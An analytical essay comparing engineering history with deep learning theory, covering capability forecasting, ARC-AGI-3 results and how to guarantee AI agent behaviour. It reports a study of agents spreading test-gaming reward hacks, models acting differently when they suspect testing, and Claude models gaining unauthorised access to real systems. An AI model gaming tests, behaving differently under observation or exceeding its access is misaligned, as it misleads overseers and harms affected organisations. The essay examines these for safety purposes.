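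*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that luck also plays a part. The researchers reset the last layer of a half-billion-parameter model with 80 different sets of random values and retrained it each time on text that was 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of models scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the right format. The other group scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. A model three times as large learned the format consistently. The chance of learning a skill can therefore rise gradually with size even when a single series of models seems to jump. The two groups also remained distinct when the researchers measured loss, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the jump. However, resetting one layer is only a substitute for training from scratch, and luck may matter less in the largest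 models.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Sun and Wang's analysis of thousands of public models, which found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks. This is evidence against sudden jumps as a general rule, but if model families jumped at different sizes, their combined results could still look gradual.

### Forecasting performance on a task

In 2025, Lourie and colleagues found a close fit between loss and performance on 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, as loss fell, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, one research group's models improved and then got worse, while another group's improved steadily. The groups used different architectures and different numbers of answer options.

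Forecasts can work better when developers keep the training method the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which accuracy often followed a simple law in compute under these conditions. Lourie and colleagues also limit their conclusion to current practice. Two newer methods do considerably better than the standard formulas.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a forecasting network on records of earlier training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks over the rest of the run with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula. It also picked the better of two runs 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the formula. A developer can use it to decide whether to continue a run, but only after starting it. The tests covered only multiple-choice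 tasks.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, forecast the scores of larger models from small ones that can't yet do the task. They do this by giving the small models help:

1. Test several small models on the same problems while revealing different shares of a worked solution.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve in which accuracy depends on a × log(compute) + b × hint + c.
3. Set the hint to zero and the compute to that of the large model.

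Without hints, the models in the most detailed series scored near zero on school mathematics until training compute reached about 10²² operations. When shown half the words of the solution, models trained with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. The hints therefore reveal differences between small models that all score near zero without them.

Across several model families and tests, the hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard law. For one model that scored 12%, the standard law predicted nearly 100%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. When a stronger model helped choose each word, results from small models predicted the score of a model with 1,000 times their compute to within 3 points. The average error in that series was 3.3 points, but it rose to 10.2 when most sizes had only one training run, which supports Zhao's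 point about luck.

The method needs worked solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried it on safety tests. An error of 4 percentage points is small for a mathematics score but far too large for a behaviour that must occur in fewer than one case in a million.

### Forecasts for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The nonprofit ARC Prize (2026) launched it on 25 March 2026. People could solve every game, while the best AI scored 0.26%. The table adds results from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figures are ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

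| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.26% | – |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| By early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Models improved on ARC-AGI-3 faster than forecasters expected. In June, traders in a small play-money market, Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, put the chance of a model reaching 50% by the end of the year at 52%. One reached it within three months. According to a comment on Hacker News, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, had expected a model to master this one in about a year. It took about half that time. ARC Prize had also expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could solve the games, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

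Part of the early difficulty came from the test setup. The standard setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from its memory. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise older material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% by the same measure, which rewards efficient play. But the setup can't explain all of the improvement over time, because scores under the standard setup also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between two models.

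GPT-5.5 scored 0.26% and 0.4%, which gives almost no trend to extend. Hints might have helped, but an outsider would need the training compute to fit a scaling law, and OpenAI has not published it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing each model alone can also miss a behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Correct code failed that test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. The agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

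Most of the agents used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave these results:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A team record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The contrast between 4% and 94% may exaggerate the effect, because those cheats came from live teammates, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads others to cheat too. Vaid avoided this bias in other experiments by planting the cheat. One accepted cheat then raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. This is strong evidence that seeing the cheat caused the copying. Agents may have taken its acceptance as permission, or learned a method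 that worked.

In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept that share to 12%. Cheating does not always spread, since no agents cheated on a second problem. The spread also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

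Testers could have found a warning sign without building a team of agents, because adding one sentence about acceptance made lone agents cheat in 30 of 68 cases. Testing lone agents without that sentence would have missed most of the problem.

### Where the bridge comparison fits

The Millennium Bridge is the closest of the bridge cases to Vaid's experiments, because in both, an influence that designers could ignore with a few people or agents became important with many. One person walking across hardly moves a footbridge, but the swaying can become a problem when many people respond to it at once. Similarly, one agent working alone seldom cheats, but cheating becomes a problem when many agents read the same record.

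AI developers can run hundreds of copies of a finished model together before releasing it, whereas Moisseiff could not test a full-size copy of his bridge in a storm. But bridge engineers usually knew in what respect a design went beyond experience, because they could compare its span, width or weight with those of earlier bridges. An AI developer may change a model's size, training data, tools and number of agents at the same time, and has no comparable measurement that shows when the combination is outside the tested range.

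Forgetting over a generation can't explain surprises in AI either, because the people who design a test are usually still at work when a new model beats it. They also have far less time to learn from one design before the next arrives. A jump in ability differs from a collapse, but it becomes a safety problem if a safeguard depends on the model being unable to do something. For example, a developer who considered a model safe in July because it could not find its way around an unfamiliar environment would have needed another reason by September.

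## How long theory took, and whether it came before or after practice

Whether theory can catch up with deep learning depends partly on how long theory takes, and that has varied a great deal between fields.

### Four timelines

| | Beams and frames | Steam engines | Fracture | Aerodynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First working artefact or rule | Antiquity | 1712, Newcomen's engine | 1843, Rankine's advice on axles | 1903, the Wright brothers' aeroplane |
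| First substantially correct theory | 1713, Parent | 1824, Carnot | 1920, Griffith | 1918, Prandtl |
| First widely used design manual | 1826, Navier | 1859, Rankine | 1973, Tada, Paris and Irwin | 1926, Glauert |
| Early code that required it | 1909, London's rules for steel frames | None | 1974, US Air Force | 1927, US approval of aircraft types |
| Artefact to theory | Over 1,700 years | 112 years | 77 years | 15 years |
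| Theory to manual | 113 years | 35 years | 53 years | 8 years |
| Manual to code | 83 years | – | 1 year | 1 year |

Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer, found a way to calculate the lift and drag of a whole wing, and Hermann Glauert's textbook taught it to British designers. The codes are hard to compare because regulators mostly want proof that something will not break. No code required engine builders to use Carnot's limit, and the American aircraft rules dealt largely with airframe strength.

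Other reasonable choices of date change these intervals by decades. Starting from Watt's patent of 1769 instead of Newcomen's engine shortens the interval before Carnot's theory from 112 years to 55. Starting from Newcomen but counting Clausius's corrected theory of 1850 as the first correct one gives 138 years. Griffith's formula did not work for most metals, and using Irwin's 1957 version as the end date lengthens the interval for fracture from 77 years to 114. For beams, starting with Galileo's attempt in 1638 gives 75 years.

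In aerodynamics, whether theory or practice came first depends on which theory and which aircraft are compared. George Cayley built a glider that carried a person in 1853, 65 years before Prandtl's theory. But the German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta calculated the lift on a thin curved plate in 1902, a year before the Wrights' first powered flight, although the Wrights did not use his result.

A more informative measure is the time from the first artefact to a manual that designers could use, which was 23 years for aeroplanes, 130 for fracture and 147 for steam engines. Deep learning has gone 83 years without such a manual, counting from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, or 14 years counting from 2012, when a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Simon and colleagues say that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades, and list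 ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next ten years. If they are right, deep learning would get there within 24 years of 2012, about as fast as aerodynamics, the quickest of the four.

### Rahimi, LeCun and alchemy

In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won a test-of-time award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) recounts that Rahimi used the acceptance speech to call machine learning "alchemy", because it relied on a growing number of tricks that worked well but few people understood. Rahimi thought this was acceptable for sharing photographs but not for systems that affect health care.

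Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objected. The argument of LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Working devices have "almost always" come before the theory that explains them. LeCun's examples are the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and data communication, and the computer.
2. This happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance.
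3. Researchers who use only methods they can explain give up methods that work better.
4. A lack of theory is therefore no reason to criticise deep learning, and anyone unhappy about it should help to build the theory.

LeCun supports the third premise with the field's history. Researchers neglected neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, because nobody could guarantee that training would settle on a good solution. LeCun compares their preference for provable methods to searching for lost keys under a street light because it is bright there.

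In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up progress, but complained about teaching. Practitioners talked about whole models rather than small building blocks, so newcomers could not see why anything worked. Rahimi asked for "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would let experienced people pass on their intuitions. That is much less than asking for a complete theory, and LeCun's argument does not count against it.

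### Did practice really come first?

The steam engine is LeCun's best-known example of practice coming before theory, but it only partly fits, because a correct theory of the force that drove Newcomen's engine came before the engine itself. The engine filled a cylinder with steam, and a jet of water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum. The weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Evangelista Torricelli had shown in the 1640s that air has weight and exerts pressure, and in 1690 Denis Papin had made a small piston work by condensing steam. It is uncertain how much Newcomen knew of this work.

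The influence of heat research on Watt is more disputed. In the early 1760s Joseph Black, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, measured latent heat, the heat that steam gives off as it condenses at a constant temperature. Watt, who repaired instruments at the university, noticed that steam could heat about six times its own weight of cold water to boiling point. Black's discovery explains why, since a kilogram of steam releases about 2,260 kilojoules as it condenses, and warming a kilogram of water from 15 °C to 100 °C takes only about 356.

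Watt denied that Black's theory of latent heat had suggested the separate condenser, although some writers conclude that the invention was an application of Black's science. Watt did credit Black with setting an example in reasoning and experiment. Watt's denial is plausible because the main waste in Newcomen's engine came from reheating the cylinder after each jet of cold water. Discovering that required careful measurements of steam and heat, but not a theory of latent heat. Black also helped Watt by lending him money.

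Whether practice came first in LeCun's other examples depends on which theory one has in mind. Radio did come before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had published the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, about thirty years before anyone sent messages with them. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, and the first electronic one to store its own program ran in 1948. The telescope fits LeCun's claim better, although Johannes Kepler explained how it worked within three years of its appearance in 1608. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* supports LeCun's view but also gives a clear case of theory coming first, satellite navigation, which would drift by about 7 miles a day without Einstein's general relativity.

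A more accurate version of the first premise is that practice usually comes before a complete theory but often after a partial one. Deep learning also fits this pattern, because its method for adjusting a network's parameters comes from calculus and its measure of error comes from probability theory.

The second premise is fairly well supported. Carnot wrote about engines because they mattered to industry, and Griffith worked for an aircraft laboratory and Irwin for a naval one. But Euler found the formula for buckling while studying the mathematics of curves, long before builders commonly used slender iron columns. Early theory can also go unused, as Parent's did.

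Starting with simple cases can also be a good strategy. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* accepts LeCun's point for people who need a practical result, but argues that people who want to understand the subject should begin with the cases they can analyze. Griffith did this by studying glass, which was of little use for building aircraft, and Irwin later extended the idea to metals. The simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly may prove useful in the same way.

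LeCun's historical examples cannot show that deep learning will get a theory, because they are all technologies that already have one. Alchemy is a warning that it may never get one. Alchemists developed techniques that chemists later used, but no theory ever explained how to make gold in a furnace, because doing so is impossible.

The conclusion also doesn't answer Rahimi's worry about health care. Even if practice normally comes before theory, people can get hurt in the meantime, as the Comet's passengers did. LeCun makes a good case for researching and using methods that nobody can yet explain, but that doesn't settle whether to rely on them where a failure could kill someone.

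### What made theory fast or slow

Disasters did more to speed up the use of existing theory than to produce new theory. Griffith's paper came 78 years after the axle failure near Versailles. But Irwin's method already existed when the F-111 lost its wing, and the Air Force added the method to its standards within five years. Similarly, a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905. The state had boiler rules two years later because engineers already knew how to calculate the stress in a boiler's shell.

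Good measurements mattered throughout. In 1901 the Wrights tested wing shapes in a small wind tunnel and found that the standard figure for air pressure, which went back to Smeaton, was about 50% too high. Aerodynamics also benefited from the equations of fluid flow, which mathematicians had worked out in the previous two centuries, and from laboratories that governments paid for before and during the First World War. Metallurgists had a harder time because they could not watch a dislocation move until 22 years after the theory predicted it.

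Teaching seems to have shortened the delay between theory and practice but not removed it. Parent had no school of engineers to pass on his correct theory of bending, and Coulomb had to work it out again 60 years later. Navier taught future bridge engineers, but the first documented French use of the theory on a bridge still came 15 years after his lectures were printed.

Shared data and economic need both had mixed effects on the development of theory. The monthly reports were so useful to Cornish engineers that they had little need for a theory, and Carnot developed his in France, where nobody had comparable records. The price of coal led Cornish mine owners to seek better engines rather than to develop thermodynamics. Economic need had more effect on bridge theory, because railway companies wanted spans too long to design with old rules or large safety margins.

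AI has plenty of money, talented people and commercial demand, but its most advanced developers share less than the Cornish mines did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Keeping such information private may be wise, but it means outside theorists can't use it.

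### Why deep learning might be faster

Researchers can record every weight in a network, so they do not face the metallurgists' problem. Simon and colleagues add that experiments are cheap and quick. That holds for small networks, on which a student can test an idea in an afternoon, but much less for the largest models, which only a few companies can afford to train again.

AI can also do some of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable ones.

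METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

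A doubling of progress would imply a much larger increase in the work that researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it as follows:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by a factor of 2² to 3², or 4 to 9.
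3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the factor to perhaps 10.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, calls the last figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12.

If theory depended on labour and experiments in the same way, ten times the labour would make theoretical progress about 3.2 (√10) times as fast. The 23 years that aerodynamics needed would shrink to about seven. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because METR's evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers. A theorist has to decide which quantities to study and which simplifications are harmless, and no automatic test can check those decisions.

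The evidence so far suggests agents are weaker at this kind of work. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement, though they also said the company's coding agent had helped generate key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its agents wrote. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tentatively reaches a similar conclusion.

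Proving theorems is more promising, because a computer can check many of the results. In October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them in computer-checkable form. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. AI may therefore supply Rahimi's simple theorems quickly, while people spend more time checking them and deciding which ones matter.

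### Why it might not catch up

Navier's formula still works for a beam made today, but a theory of neural networks can go out of date before anyone finishes it. Theorists spent years proving guarantees for the simpler methods that LeCun describes, and then practitioners went back to neural networks. Simon and colleagues hope that large networks trained in different ways learn similar internal representations. If so, a theory of one model would apply to many others, but nobody has yet established how far the similarity extends.

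The other difficulty is that AI speeds up the development of new models as well as the study of existing ones. Suppose a usable theory would take 20 years at the old pace, with one new generation of models a year. If AI doubles the speed of both, the theory arrives in 10 years, but developers will still have built 20 generations without it. That number falls only if AI speeds up theory more than model development, and at present the strongest evidence of acceleration is for model development.

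People at the leading companies share this concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI's growing ability to build its successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety research will keep pace. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

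Simon and colleagues consider the possibility that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They think breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone, and argue that safety requires a theory people can understand. The second argument is stronger, because if only an AI system could understand the theory, people would have to trust its assessment of whether other systems were safe.

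Developers could also give theory more time by slowing down, but OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that the effect depends on what is restricted. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down its training software, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. In August it restricted work on one class of model, Astra, because of possible hacking abilities. Astra's share of the computing hardware fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers used the freed machines for other projects, which made up about 85% of the drop.

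## What a guarantee about model behaviour would need

Companies already use AI models to act on their behalf, so they will want guarantees before anyone has a full theory of deep learning. A guarantee requires less than a full theory, so engineers have often been able to give guarantees before their theory was complete.

### The premises of a guarantee

When an engineer guarantees that a bridge will stand, the argument has six premises:

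1. The engineer has defined the failure, such as the collapse of a span.
2. The engineer has specified the loads, such as traffic and wind.
3. Someone has measured the properties that matter, such as the strength of the steel.
4. A theory or a test links those properties and loads to the failure.
5. The engineer has stated a margin or a probability to cover whatever varies or is unknown.
6. The bridge stays as it was when the engineer certified it, in both condition and use.

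The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. The engineers of the Quebec Bridge assumed the wrong loads, and the US Air Force made the last premise false when it changed how it used its T-38 trainers.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read its email and pay its invoices, and the agent must never send money without permission. The agent can pay only by filling in a form with a payee and an amount. A small program, called the gate, rejects the form unless the account holder has approved that payee and amount. The company could seek a guarantee about the gate, the model that fills in the form, or both.

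### Defining the failure

The gate identifies an unapproved payment by a mismatch between two records. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes how to prove mathematically that a program like this never lets a forbidden action through, whatever the model outputs. The method covers only rules that developers can write in terms of the form's fields and the system's state.

The account holder means more than that by "permission". The agent might describe an invoice wrongly and so get approval for a payment the account holder would have refused, or accept a free trial that turns into a paid subscription. Formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that "harm" has borderline cases on which people disagree.

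They reply that developers can often use a proxy that is easier to define. Engineers do this when they limit a floor's sag to a fraction of its span, because nobody can define exactly when a floor feels unsafe. Similarly, limiting the agent's payments to £1,000 a day caps the loss from a wrongful payment, even though it doesn't define which payments are wrongful.

### Specifying the load

A thief will search for an email that makes the agent pay, whereas the wind on a bridge is not aimed at its weakest member. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Past email is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will face once people know how it works.

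The gate avoids this problem because the proof covers every form the model could submit, regardless of which email persuaded it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends similar proofs that an agent can operate only within approved systems, but warns that they cannot eliminate all risks.

Nobody can list every email that might mislead the model. The company can restrict what the agent reads, for example to invoices from known suppliers, much as a bridge's owner can set a weight limit. However, those invoices can still contain any text, including text that misleads the model.

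### Measuring the model

The natural property to measure is how often the model tries to make an unapproved payment, but the model may recognise the tests and behave differently. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests from its 2025 report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The model had often said that it thought it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. According to the financial site Upstox, a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected a test. Anthropic called this effect moderate and said it could still learn about the important problems through better tests, interpretability tools and trial use.

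That reply is reasonable for common faults but weaker for rare ones, because they may never appear in trial use or in the tests.

A real environment can also be mistaken for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. A company that tests its payment agent with simulated money should therefore make sure that the agent is not connected to a real bank account.

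### Calculating a margin

The proof for the gate links the code to the failure, but it has its own conditions. *Containment Verification* requires every action with an outside effect to pass through the gate. The proof also applies to a formal description of the program, not the running program, so someone has to check that the two match. A proof can also be correct but empty if the situation it rules out could never arise in the formal description.

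For the model, the link has to come from testing. Suppose it makes no unapproved attempt in 30,000 varied and realistic tests. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of such attempts is below 1 in 10,000. If the agent handles a million invoices a year, that still allows up to 100 attempts a year.

If the gate wrongly passes at most 1 attempt in 1,000, and the two kinds of failure are independent, the company should expect at most 0.1 unapproved payments a year, or one per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same calculation for a car with two kinds of sensor. But independence is a strong assumption, as it was for separately written programs. A badly formatted invoice could cause both the model and the gate to fail.

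### Keeping the product as certified

A bridge changes slowly, but the company that supplies the agent's model may replace it every few months, and the owner may connect the agent to a new bank. The proof about the gate still holds when the model changes, because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the model, but it fails if the agent gets a new tool that can move money without using the form. The test results have partly the opposite weakness, because all 30,000 tests must be run again when the model is retrained.

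Developers can reply that repeating a software test costs little compared with testing a second bridge, and that a user can keep an old version of a model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of Dalrymple's paper, describes another option. The developer certifies a system for a limited time, and the system then shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone has certified it again. Aircraft inspections work much the same way.

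### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious guarantee, about what an AI system's actions do to the world. It has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of what each action would cause, including what is uncertain.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

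The gate needs no world model because its rule concerns only forms and approvals. It would need one to enforce a rule that the agent's payments must never leave the company unable to pay wages, because that also depends on when customers pay and what the bank does.

The paper gives a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a result proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000, so guarantees over short periods are much easier to get.

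Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one proposed use, in biology, would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The co-author replies that a world model can be vague as long as it is correct. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat.

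Structural engineers do the same when they assume an upper limit on the wind. This works where someone can set a useful limit, but less well for a new molecule, because the only defensible limit might be "possibly lethal", which would forbid nearly everything.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not seem to follow, because the system's knowledge could be spread across its parameters in a form that no human can check. Even an accurate model would not be enough, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions, as Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models* after reviewing 163 works. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that can be formally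 analysed from the start, and cites early results in which researchers could measure how far a learned model differed from its environment.

In engineering, a guarantee can depend on monitoring. Damage tolerance, for example, guarantees an aircraft's safety only if inspectors keep looking for cracks. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who calls the hope of proving non-trivial safety properties "risible", is therefore wrong that monitoring a system would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

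*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) raises a mathematical objection by proving that a system can't be safe, trusted and generally intelligent all at once. But it defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human capability. The result doesn't rule out guaranteeing a low, stated probability of one kind of failure.

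The main test of the approach has been a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA dropped a plan to fund a team to build specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the same abilities. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports that by May 2026 the programme had moved £18 million from machine learning to mathematical tools. The programme also judged timely international agreement on using verified gatekeepers less likely than before, and chose cybersecurity as its first focus. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

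Using AI to write verified software is less ambitious than guaranteeing what powerful AI does to the world, but it is more likely to succeed. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports it but denies that it can replace other safety work. It would also help directly with the payment agent, because the gate is the kind of small program that such tools can verify.

### Compact proofs

A different route is to prove something about the network itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. The researchers wanted a shorter proof because no computer could check every possible input to a language model.

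Researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it in value, so the largest one dominates, and the network then copies it to the output. A proof can use this explanation to check parts of the network separately.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
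| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the main parts separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give lower figures because the explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise. The proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how such errors build up from layer to layer:

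error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error is about 10 after 10 layers and over 10,000 after 20. The real error may stay tiny.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* also outlines how to build such proofs automatically instead of by hand for each network. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were meaningful within single layers but vacuous for the whole model. The paper says the method is not yet practical for large models.

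Explanations of language models may also be less stable than they look. Researchers train a second network to separate a model's concepts, and Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied such networks in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the main concepts from growing a pathogen to workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have approved a dangerous request. Ladner and Althoff calculated guaranteed limits on such changes, one layer at a time. In one layer of GPT-2, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 concepts would survive rewording. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when one word was replaced by a synonym.

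*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) asks how much confidence an explanation deserves when several others fit the same behaviour. Compact proofs offer a partial answer, because an explanation that supports a tight bound is useful even if it isn't the only one. But for the payment agent, the proof would have to cover rare failures as well as average accuracy, and someone would still have to define what counts as permission.

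### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes its use for cars, health care and high-rise buildings, and stresses that the owner has to maintain it throughout the system's life. For the payment agent, it could combine the proof about the gate, the tests of the model and a plan for retesting after each update.

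This flexibility makes safety cases the easiest of these routes to use now, but it also means they add no evidence of their own. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says the traditional method relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that modern AI has none of these. The paper offers templates for keeping the argument up to date, which help with changing designs but can't reveal an unknown failure.

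AI companies have started to publish arguments of this type. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models will contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with reviews by its own staff and by METR. Its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview defined the failure it considered as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions. Some outside reviewers were to see the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

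These reports define a failure and open their reasoning to criticism, which is an advance on a list of test scores. But "very low" is not a margin anyone can calculate with, and an engineer would have to give a number instead, such as a reliability index.

### The objection to learning mechanics

Learning mechanics is further from a guarantee than the other routes. Critics object that it describes training in general, whereas an auditor needs to know what a particular network has learned. They add that it has had little practical benefit so far, apart from methods for choosing training settings.

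Simon and colleagues accept that the theory should not try to describe everything, and compare one that did to a map as large as the world. They expect the theory to help with safety indirectly. It could identify which quantities regulators should ask about, since a technology that nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate. It could also put interpretability on firmer foundations.

The objection is right about the present. Theory might eventually help by predicting how much a model can change with further training. If it could show that a certain update would barely change how the agent treats permission, the company could avoid repeating some of its tests. No one has such a result yet, and it would require a measure of how the network represents permission, which would have to come from interpretability.

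### How boilers became safer

In the early 1900s, several hundred boilers exploded in the United States each year. Engineers could calculate the stress in a sound boiler, but they had no theory of cracks. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) nevertheless produced a boiler code, dated 1914 and issued in 1915, which many states and cities made law. It set the working pressure with a simple formula:

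working pressure = strength of plate × thickness × strength of joint ÷ (radius × 5)

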